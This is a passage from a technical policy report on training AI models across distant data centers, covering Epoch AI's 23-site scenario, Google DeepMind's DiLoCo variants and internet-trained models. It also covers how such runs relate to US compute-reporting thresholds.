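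DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* calls this the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind, although Microsoft had announced a link more than ten times as long the year before. The case is important mainly because WhiteFiber, which built it, rents out chips to other companies. If WhiteFiber's figures are right, a developer could get a fast multi-site cluster without owning a data center or any fiber.

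### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI used its hypothetical run on 23 sites to test how far ordinary data parallelism can extend. Few places in the United States can supply 10 gigawatts to one customer, but many gas power plants stand idle for most of the year. So Epoch AI picked 23 plants in the eastern states, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center next to each one. Together, the data centers would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 3.7 million chips. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them.

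The model in the study has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token, which is a word or fragment of text. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI studied only pre-training because it is the hardest kind of training to divide among data centers.

How often the sites must synchronize depends on the size of a batch. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but past a certain size they improve the model very little for the extra computation. From published research on smaller runs, Epoch AI extrapolated a limit of 1.1 billion tokens per batch. (DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million.) That gives

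2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

and, over 100 days, about 4.8 seconds for each update. The quarter of a second allowed for synchronization is about 5% of that. At worst, this would add five days to the run. In practice it would add fewer, because chips can begin sending part of the gradient while they compute the rest.

The sites would synchronize by passing partial sums around the ring. Each site divides its gradient into 23 parts. For each part, one site after another adds its contribution until the sum is complete, and the result is then sent back to all the sites. Every link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction, however many sites take part. For 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI specified links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Sending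 the data at that rate takes about 190 milliseconds, and the light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers.

A faster run would leave less margin. To finish the same run in ten days with ten times as many chips, the sites would have to complete an update every half second, and synchronization would take almost half as long as the computing. Distance would still account for only 24 milliseconds of the synchronization time, so a company could mostly solve the problem by adding fiber.

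Linking data centers with fiber is cheap compared with building them. Epoch AI assumed $53,000 per kilometer to bury a cable and $6,700 for the 120 pairs of fibers and their casing, which comes to about $290 million. Network switches would add $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that the buildings would cost, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

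That estimate is probably too low, because Epoch AI's list of assumptions includes no price for the optical transceivers that put the signal on the fiber. Each link needs about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at both ends of each channel, so the whole ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. If they cost $10,000 each, the network would cost almost $4 billion. Patel's figure of more than $10 billion for Microsoft's fiber deals also suggests that real networks cost more, although Microsoft's serves many purposes besides training. Still, $4 billion is only about 4% of the construction cost, so a company could afford the network, as Epoch AI concluded.

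Epoch AI does not expect companies to prefer such a design. Long links add points of failure, and the software that schedules work and saves progress becomes more complicated. The company would have to follow different permit rules, find skilled workers in 23 places, and get permission to lay cable across state lines. The 23 sites could also run only training methods that tolerate slow links, whereas a single campus can run any method, including future ones that need much more communication. Epoch AI also doubts that all of these power plants could spare so much capacity.

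The argument for using several sites is that it is hard to get enough power at one. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build power lines and plants for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore predicted that companies would build the largest single sites they could, up to about a gigawatt, and link them when they needed more. For totals above 10 gigawatts, it expected linked sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Colossus 2 and Fairwater are consistent with that prediction so far.

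### What site reports would show

All 23 sites would have been reportable under the 2023 order. The smallest would hold about 1,530 racks with a combined 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than five times the threshold. The supercomputers on which OpenAI now trains would also have been reportable. At the chip speed Epoch AI uses, a cluster of 131,000 GB200 chips performs about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A government that applied the old threshold today would easily find these facilities, and their operators would have little reason to hide them.

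The reports would still be misleading about the training run. The largest of the 23 sites, at a plant in Maryland with 779 megawatts to spare, would have about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Working alone at 30% utilization, it would take 3.7 years to complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the smallest site would take more than nine. An official who assessed each report separately would conclude that no site in the country could finish such a run soon, even though the 23 sites together would finish it in about 100 days.

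Finding the sites also depends on the threshold staying low. The largest single site now has 22 times the capacity that the order treated as reportable, so a government writing a new rule would be tempted to set a higher level and spare the many ordinary data centers that now exceed the old one. Applying higher thresholds to the power plants on Epoch AI's list shows what would happen:

| Site threshold (FLOP/s) | Sites that would report | Share of the run's capacity |
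|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| 7.5 × 10^20 | 11 of 23 | 59% |
| 10^21 | 3 of 23 | 21% |
| 1.5 × 10^21 | none | 0% |

Colossus 2, at 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, would exceed all of these thresholds. A rule using the threshold in the last row would therefore cover Colossus 2, today's largest single site, but none of the sites in a training run whose combined capacity is nine times as large.

The definition of a site also changes the result. Two listed plants in Monroe, Georgia, are about 300 meters apart, and two in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart. If a rule merged each pair, five sites instead of three would reach the 10^21 reporting threshold, and they would hold 38% of the capacity.

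A developer would have to divide this run among nearly 200 sites to keep each one below the original threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI briefly considered more than 1,000 sites and concluded that the network would need a different design and that such small data centers would offer little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them". Concealment is much easier for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is large enough to be reportable under the order but small by current standards. The hypothetical company with three sites could complete such a run in under a month, and Google may have trained Gemini 2.5 without using 10^20 FLOP/s in any one building.

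Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fiber would reveal a hidden network, because connecting many sites takes large construction projects. Their argument is reasonable for a new ring like Epoch AI's, which would need trenches along highways and permits from several states. It applies less well to fiber already in the ground, which Microsoft used for part of its network, or to capacity that a developer rents from a company such as WhiteFiber. Even when a cable permit shows that two sites can exchange data, it doesn't show whether they are training the same model.

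These networks are far faster than the 100 or 300 gigabits per second in the US texts. The order's single-data-center condition would still have counted the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites separately, while the Commerce Department's proposal could have counted them together. Their combined capacity is only an upper limit on what one training run could use, because Microsoft also uses these sites to run finished models for customers and to train several models at once. Only Microsoft or its customer knows how much of that capacity a given model received.

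## DiLoCo and its successors at Google DeepMind

Microsoft and Google built networks fast enough for distant sites to synchronize at every training step. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have instead worked on synchronizing so rarely that a slow network is enough. They call their method DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It matters for the US rules because they used a fast network as the sign that a group of machines could train a model together.

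### How the algorithm works

DiLoCo begins with an identical replica of the model at each site. Within a site, the chips can use ordinary data parallelism over fast links, and together they count as one replica. Each replica has its own share of the training text. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Every replica makes H ordinary updates on its own data without contacting the others. These are its local steps.
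2. Each replica works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. An "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models, for the local steps. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change based on that parameter's recent gradients. The outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that are consistent across rounds.

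Let θ stand for the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θ_m for those of replica m after its H local steps. With M replicas, the outer update is:

change in replica m: Δ_m = θ − θ_m

average change: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

momentum: v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

shared model: θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves, and μ sets how much of the earlier movement it keeps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *DiLoCo*, using η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

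Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two replicas end the round with 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the shared parameter to 0.92. In the first round, when there is no earlier momentum, DiLoCo lowers it by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. The result is about 0.894, which is lower than either replica's value.

The outer optimizer treats Δ as a gradient, although Δ is the result of many updates and in general isn't the gradient of any function. The justification is therefore experimental. In the 2023 tests, plain averaging and an outer version of Adam both gave worse models than Nesterov momentum. Plain averaging is the basis of federated averaging, an older method that Google researchers developed to train models on phones without collecting users' data.

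### Bandwidth for 100 billion parameters

Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each training step takes 10 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each site sends 1.6 terabits whenever the two synchronize. If they synchronize after every step, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second. If they synchronize every 100 steps (H = 100), the 1.6 terabits can be spread over 1,000 seconds, so the average falls to 1.6 gigabits per second. Compressing each parameter's change to 4 bits reduces the average to 0.4 gigabits per second.

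| Synchronization | Average sent by each site | Compared with 100 Gbit/s (2023 order) | Compared with 300 Gbit/s (2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 160 Gbit/s | Above | Below |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 1.6 Gbit/s | 1/63 | 1/188 |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 0.4 Gbit/s | 1/250 | 1/750 |

In the bottom row, the model would need 25 trillion parameters for the average to reach 100 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's hypothetical run on 23 sites, with a 72-trillion-parameter model and an update every 4.8 seconds, would need about 600 gigabits per second on each link. That exceeds both legal conditions but is a ten-thousandth of the capacity Epoch AI specified for ordinary data parallelism.

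These averages assume that data flows all the time, but in the original DiLoCo it flows only at the end of each round, while the replicas stop and wait. Over a link of 1.6 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 1,000 seconds, as long as the round itself, and the chips would be idle half the time. To keep them busy 95% of the time, the two sites would need about 30 gigabits per second. The original method thus reduces the total amount of data much more than it reduces the link speed that a developer has to buy.

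### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters, which were small even by 2023 standards. For the main test, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the usual way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas of that model then trained for another 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps.

The researchers compared models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication. A single replica trained alone for the same number of steps reached 16.23.

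DiLoCo's eight replicas saved time by working in parallel, but some of their work was redundant. A single replica that made eight times as many updates in sequence reached 14.72 with the same amount of computation, though it took eight times as long.

Increasing the number of replicas from eight to 64 lowered perplexity by only 0.06, to 14.96. The larger run used eight times as many chips and, because each replica trained for the same number of steps, processed eight times as much text.

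The method tolerated long gaps between synchronizations much better. Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%. The method also worked when the replicas trained on text about different subjects, and when the researchers discarded half the messages at random, which raised perplexity by at most 2.1%. A multi-site developer could therefore probably accept an unreliable connection, at least for models of this size.

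### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method needed a fast link for the burst of data at the end of each round. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes that spread out or shrink that burst.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizes each fragment at a different time. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments. Each fragment still trains locally for 100 steps between synchronizations, but the sites exchange one fragment every two or three steps instead of the whole model at once.

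The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged version arrives, the local version has changed, so the replica blends the two. In the main experiments, the replicas trained for one step during the exchange. In tests with longer delays, loss rose by less than 0.2% at up to ten steps, and the researchers advised a limit of five.

Finally, they compressed each number from 16 or 32 bits to 4. One bit gives the sign and three give the size as a power of two, so the receiving site gets only the direction and rough size of each change. The sites add up the compressed numbers at full precision so that rounding errors don't accumulate.

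Douillard and colleagues used a simulator to estimate how much bandwidth each change saves. For a model of 100 billion parameters, two replicas, H = 100 and 4.9 seconds of computing per step, it gave the following link speeds for keeping the chips busy 95% of the time:

| Method | Simulated link speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 390.7 |
| Original DiLoCo | 49.4 |
| With fragments | 11.0 |
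| With fragments and training during the exchange | 5.2 |
| With fragments, training during the exchange and 4-bit numbers | 1.1 |

Only ordinary data parallelism needs a link that meets the network conditions in the US texts. The original DiLoCo falls below both conditions, even without compression.

The simulator covers only the timing of computing and communication. To test whether the changes harm the model, the researchers trained models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, mostly with two replicas. At 4 billion parameters, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 2.26 for Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 and 2.25 for ordinary training. In a longer test, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45 with either method. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data in that test, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. The researchers estimated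 that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, ordinary training would have taken 46 days and Streaming DiLoCo about nine hours.

Four replicas did slightly worse than two. The difference in loss was 0.07 after 25 billion tokens and 0.02 after 250 billion. Frontier developers train for a long time relative to the size of their models, so the second figure is probably the better guide for them.

Another team used only part of the method, and training failed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports two runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which replicas continued for five steps during each exchange, but synchronized the whole model at once and without compression. In both runs the loss jumped at the synchronizations and training eventually broke down, after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 with H = 30. The team had checked the details with the original researchers because Google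 had not released its code. It argues that fragments are crucial for stability because they expose only a small part of the model to outdated information at any time. That seems plausible, and it means that a developer can't pick freely among the three changes. The failed runs do not contradict Google's main results, which used fragments and a delay of one step.

### How the penalty changes with size and replicas

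A small penalty at 1 billion parameters could grow into a serious one at 1 trillion. To test whether the penalty grows with model size, Charles, Teston and colleagues trained models of nine sizes with the original DiLoCo and H = 30 for *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). For the seven sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each number of replicas. They extrapolated from the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Within each size, every model trained on the same amount of text, so a higher loss means that the method trained the model less effectively with the same computation.

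This table gives the loss compared with ordinary data parallelism for five of the sizes:

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

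Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty falls steadily as models grow and rises with the number of replicas. With two replicas it disappears, and DiLoCo comes out slightly ahead. (A single replica saves no communication. It does better than ordinary training because the outer momentum helps even without other sites.)

Offsetting a small increase in loss can take a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as models grow. By the study's formulas, a developer with eight replicas and a 1.1% loss penalty would need about a quarter more training compute. With four replicas and a 0.3% penalty, it would need about 6% more. Either increase would be tolerable for a company that can't get enough power at one site.

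The evidence for larger models is less clear than Charles and colleagues suggest. They fitted a separate curve to the results for each number of replicas. The curve for four replicas crosses the curve for ordinary training at a few billion parameters, which predicts that four replicas would beat ordinary training at 10 billion. Instead, they were 0.3% worse, a gap no smaller than at 2.4 billion. The researchers describe their predictions as accurate to within a few percentage points, but the differences between the methods are far smaller than that. The 10-billion-parameter runs also used predicted settings, so better tuning might have closed the gap. The safest reading is that the penalty stays small up to this size, but whether it keeps shrinking is unknown.

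The study also combines model size and replicas in one formula:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. Each doubling of the replicas raises the predicted loss by about 0.8%. With 64 replicas, the predicted loss is 4.9% higher than with one, and making up for that would take about 2.7 times the training compute. This is a rough extrapolation, because the study tested no more than eight replicas. The formula probably overstates the increase for large models. At 2.4 billion parameters, it predicts a loss 2.4% higher with eight replicas than with one, but the measured difference was 1.5%. Still, it helps explain why a developer would rather divide a run among eight large sites than among hundreds of small ones.

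Two other findings make DiLoCo easier to use at scale. The best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and on H but hardly on model size, so developers can tune it on small models with little compute. DiLoCo also works well with larger batches than ordinary training does, so developers can use more chips and finish sooner.

Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. H = 1 did worst. Above that, a longer gap between synchronizations raised the loss, but less so for larger models. They then simulated the bandwidth that the original DiLoCo would need to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. With H = 100, Meta's Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) would need 33.9 gigabits per second, compared with 324 for ordinary training. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would need 72, compared with 687.

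DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token. This reduces the compute needed for training, but the replicas must still exchange changes to all 671 billion parameters. Many frontier models have this design, so they need more bandwidth than their training compute alone would suggest. The methods in Streaming DiLoCo reduce bandwidth needs by more than this design raises them. In that paper's simulation of DeepSeek-V3, 4 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips busy almost all the time.

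### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep the same pace. If a chip fails at one site, the other sites have to wait for that site at the next synchronization. With hundreds of thousands of chips, something fails every few minutes, and the waiting adds up. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, lets each replica continue at its own pace.

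In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, groups of AI chips called learners each train one replica of the model. A central synchronizer, the "syncer", keeps the shared version and performs the outer optimization. Its arithmetic is fairly simple, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. A rule that counts AI computing capacity would therefore give almost no weight to the syncer, the one component that connects all the sites.

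In Google's main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and H was 24, so one fragment came up for synchronization at every step. The exchange could take up to two steps, during which the learners kept training. For each fragment, the syncer goes through these operations:

1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that others can join. This extra time is the grace window.
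3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, and leaves out the rest.
4. It merges their changes, applies Nesterov momentum, and sends the new fragment to all the learners it can reach.

Google usually set the quorum to one, so that a single working learner was enough to keep the run going. The length of the grace window depends on the slack in the schedule:

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

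The syncer uses only part of this slack, which prevents the extra wait from delaying the learners.

An experiment with two generations of chips shows why the grace window is needed. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The syncer was often merging the work of just one learner. Adding the grace window kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

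Because learners work at different speeds, the syncer also weights their contributions:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

The first factor gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since their last update. The second gives more weight to those that used larger batches, whose gradients are less noisy.

Another problem is that the outer update shrinks as more replicas are merged. The replicas' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of eight is only about 35% as long as each one. Google's solution is to average the lengths and directions separately for all parts of the model except the table that represents individual tokens. This made little difference with 8 replicas but clearly improved the model with 16.

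#### Recovery from failures

A learner that stops briefly can resume with its slightly outdated replica, because the regular fragment updates will bring it up to date within a round. A learner that has been away for too long, or is new to the run, needs a recent copy of the whole model and the AdamW optimizer state from a healthy learner. During the transfer, which may take a while between distant sites, the receiving learner stores incoming fragment updates and applies them at the end. All the other learners continue to train.

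The same procedure lets a developer add sites during a run. In one experiment, Google started with 4 learners and at times raised the number to 16, to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. The run finished in 62% of the original time, with no clear loss in quality. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80%, because it had to pause whenever machines joined.

For a government, this means the list of sites in a training run could change from week to week. A site could contribute to the run only at night and serve customers during the day.

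#### Simulated bandwidth and useful training time

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) leads with two comparisons from simulations. In one, training across eight data centers requires 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth with ordinary data parallelism and 0.84 with the new method. Both figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, steps of 1 second, and chips that compute 95% of the time.

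Part of that difference comes from compression to 4-bit numbers, which is assumed in the 0.84 figure but not in the figure for ordinary training. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, which is still a sixtieth of the bandwidth for ordinary training.

The bandwidth required also rises with the number of data centers. With the chips equally busy, ordinary training of this model needs 113 gigabits per second across two data centers and 198 across eight. On a ring of n sites, the traffic on each link is proportional to 2 × (n − 1) / n, which is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and never reaches 2.

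Compression also has a limit, and developers using this simple form cannot go much below 4 bits. In a real test with a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, while going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

The other simulated comparison measures goodput, Google's term for the share of available chip time spent on productive training steps. The simulation assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. At that failure rate, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners achieves 88% goodput, compared with 27% for ordinary training.

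The 27% figure is for a system that must stop entirely when a chip fails. Google's Gemini 2.5 run already used software that lets training continue on fewer chips. With that software, ordinary training achieves 58% in the same simulation, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage is also smaller with fewer chips, at 98% against 88% with 150,000 chips.

Dividing the chips into more learners confines each failure to a smaller group, so 16 learners do better than 8, reaching 93%. A company might therefore use Decoupled DiLoCo even if all its chips were in one place. Having a reason to adopt the method that is unrelated to distance or regulation makes it more likely to spread. Once a company trains this way on one campus, moving some learners to another campus requires much less new engineering.

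#### Real training runs

The announcement's third comparison uses models that Google actually trained, in the style of its Gemma 4 family. Their average benchmark scores were 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with ordinary training. In the paper, the models with averages this close have 5 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. The failures in these tests followed a simulated schedule, but the researchers actually removed part of the computation when the schedule called for a failure.

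A difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, since the image score for ordinary training varied between 58.5 and 59.4 in the same set of tests depending on the simulated failures, which should barely affect it. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on less text, all scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on image tasks with Decoupled DiLoCo than with ordinary training, though the larger two scored slightly higher on text tasks. The deficit seems to vanish with more training, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo beat its ordinarily trained counterpart on both kinds of task.

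Google also checked whether the models respond normally to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The results were mixed but showed no general weakness. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the ordinary one on a mathematics test (35.4 to 23.8) and lower on a knowledge test (18.6 to 21.4).

To test training across distant sites, which none of these comparisons required, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is roughly what data centers can achieve over existing internet connections, without new fiber.

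The run was about as fast as the same method with all the learners in one data center. Each synchronization took less time than one computing step, so the network did not slow the chips. The run is the strongest evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works over long distances, because it involved real delays and equipment. The links' speed was at most a twentieth of the network threshold in the 2023 order and a sixtieth of the one in the later proposal.

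Douillard adds that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That figure is weaker evidence, because Google gave the conventional run the same slow links. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. Google's multi-data-center Gemini runs show that ordinary synchronization works well with a suitable network. The 12-billion-parameter run shows that a developer can do without such a network.

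### Limits of the method

DiLoCo divides the data among sites but not the model, so every site must hold a full replica. As with ordinary data parallelism, this rules out home computers, but a data center far below the old US reporting level could still take part. Each site must also store the previous shared model and the outer momentum, which together take up two-thirds as much memory as the parameters and the AdamW state. But Douillard and colleagues point out that a site can keep most of this extra data in CPU memory, which is cheaper.

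The falling returns from extra replicas are a more serious constraint. Google's published tests used at most 64 replicas in 2023 and 16 in 2026, and in some of the 2026 tests quality was slightly lower with 16 replicas than with 8. If a developer has to stay near eight, a run's total capacity is about eight times that of the largest site it can use. Lowering the site threshold would then reduce the size of the runs that escape it, because the developer could not make up for smaller sites by adding more of them.

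Even eight sites, each just below the old threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, would together perform 10^26 FLOP in 3.6 days at 40% utilization. If they needed a quarter more computing to make up for the DiLoCo penalty, they would take 4.5 days.

Such a fast run would need links with much more bandwidth than Google's test did. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP suits a model of about 900 billion parameters. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used, the eight sites would complete a step in about 1.1 seconds. At H = 100 and 4 bits per parameter, each link would have to carry about 60 gigabits per second, which is below the figures in both the order and the proposal. At H = 24, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, each link would have to carry about 250 gigabits per second, which is above the order's figure but below the proposal's. If the sites were a tenth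 of the size, the run would take 36 days, and each link would need 6 gigabits per second at H = 100 or 25 at H = 24.

That example goes well beyond anything Google has published. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this formula, the 10-billion-parameter models in the scaling study took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each, and the 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22, less than 1/3,000 of the order's run threshold. The 12-billion-parameter model would have to train on 1,400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Google's real tests used around a thousand chips, while the simulated ones assumed up to 2.4 million.

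Because of this gap, the method could work worse or better at larger scales than the published results suggest. Penalties too small to see at 10 billion parameters could matter at a trillion, and nobody has shown publicly that 4-bit updates remain harmless there. But the measured penalties have mostly fallen or stayed flat as models and training budgets grew, and computing time per step tends to grow with model size, which gives the data more time to arrive. Douillard presents the method as one of several that Google is exploring for future models. Google is well placed to hide the remaining difficulties because it owns the sites, the chips and the links. Teams outside the company have had to test low-communication training without those advantages.

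## Training runs over intercontinental and public internet links

The startup Prime Intellect, which made INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI, which released Covenant-72B in 2026, trained models over the public internet on computers that other people contributed. In November 2026, another company, Core Automation, reported a run that it directed by itself on two clusters about 9,000 miles apart.

### INTELLECT-1

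Thirty companies and individuals supplied the servers for INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists them, many only by an online handle. The servers, each with eight H100s, were in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. The run began in October 2024 with four servers and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100s.

Prime Intellect used the original form of DiLoCo with 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes. The nodes then stopped and exchanged their changes as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Synchronizing a hundredth as often and sending a quarter as many bits each time reduced the traffic by a factor of 400.

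The connections between nodes ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, and the time lost depended on where the nodes were:

| Location of the nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The main problem was slow and unreliable connections. Distance alone mattered very little, because light in fiber could circle the Earth in a fifth of a second. The nodes passed data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange, and a fast link could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, with 14 nodes and about 150 gigabits to carry over each link, the median worldwide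 exchange ran at only about 0.3 gigabits per second, about 1/300 of the network speed in the 2023 order.

The run processed a trillion tokens in 42 days, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At the efficiency Jaghouar and colleagues measured without communication, 112 H100s in one place would have needed about two weeks. Communication took at most 17% of the time, so most of the difference must have come from interruptions and from having fewer machines for much of the run. Training paused for 30 to 60 minutes when a node joined. When four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team had to return to a saved copy of the model.

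INTELLECT-1 performed modestly for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model with 30% more parameters that trained on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9%. LLaMA-7B, which is smaller than INTELLECT-1, scored lower on MMLU (35.1%) but higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (78.2% compared with 72.3%). These models learned from different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Kryś and colleagues add that early projects like this one were mainly meant to show that such training was feasible.

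### Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect chose who could take part, but Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval and rewarded contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the whole run. The figure is a minimum because the team could track only account numbers, which can change hands.

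Each contributor needed a machine with at least eight B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100, and few people have one at home. Eight B200s have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s and about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, so this was close to the smallest machine that could hold a full replica.

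The model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its training compute was:

6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used. The system accepted updates from at most 20 contributors per round, and from 16.9 on average.

#### Compression and error feedback

Covenant AI used a variant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, which sends only a small part of each replica's changes. After 30 local steps, every contributor does the following:

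1. It adds the new changes to whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
2. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest changes in each block.
3. It rounds each of those changes to 2 bits and sends it with its position in the block.
4. It stores everything it has not sent, including the rounding errors, for the next round.

The first and last steps are called error feedback. If Δ is the change from the latest local steps and e is the stored remainder, then

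sent = round(largest 64 of each block in (0.95 × e_old + Δ))

e_new = 0.95 × e_old + Δ − sent

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.03 in every round, and a change must reach 0.08 to be among the 64 largest in its block. After the first round, the contributor stores 0.03. In the second round, the total is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.03, or 0.0585, still too small. In the third round, it reaches 0.0856, and the contributor sends it. If rounding turns it into 0.08, the remaining 0.0056 stays in storage. Without error feedback, the contributor would never send this parameter's small but steady changes.

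The error feedback used by Lidin and colleagues multiplies the stored remainder by 0.95 every round, which discards 5% of it. Their statement that error feedback allows heavy compression without losing information is therefore slightly too strong.

For each block of 4,096 changes, SparseLoCo sends 64, using 12 bits for each one's position and 2 for its value. That takes 896 bits, whereas sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072, about 146 times as many. SparseLoCo therefore uses about 0.22 bits per parameter, compared with 4 in Google's main experiments. Google's simpler compression did serious harm at 2 bits, but Covenant AI sent far less and still got a usable model. Error feedback is probably a large part of the reason.

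#### Link speed and time spent computing

A compressed update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. Contributors upload it to a storage service run by Cloudflare, and everyone then downloads the updates the system has accepted. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They report link speeds of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads.

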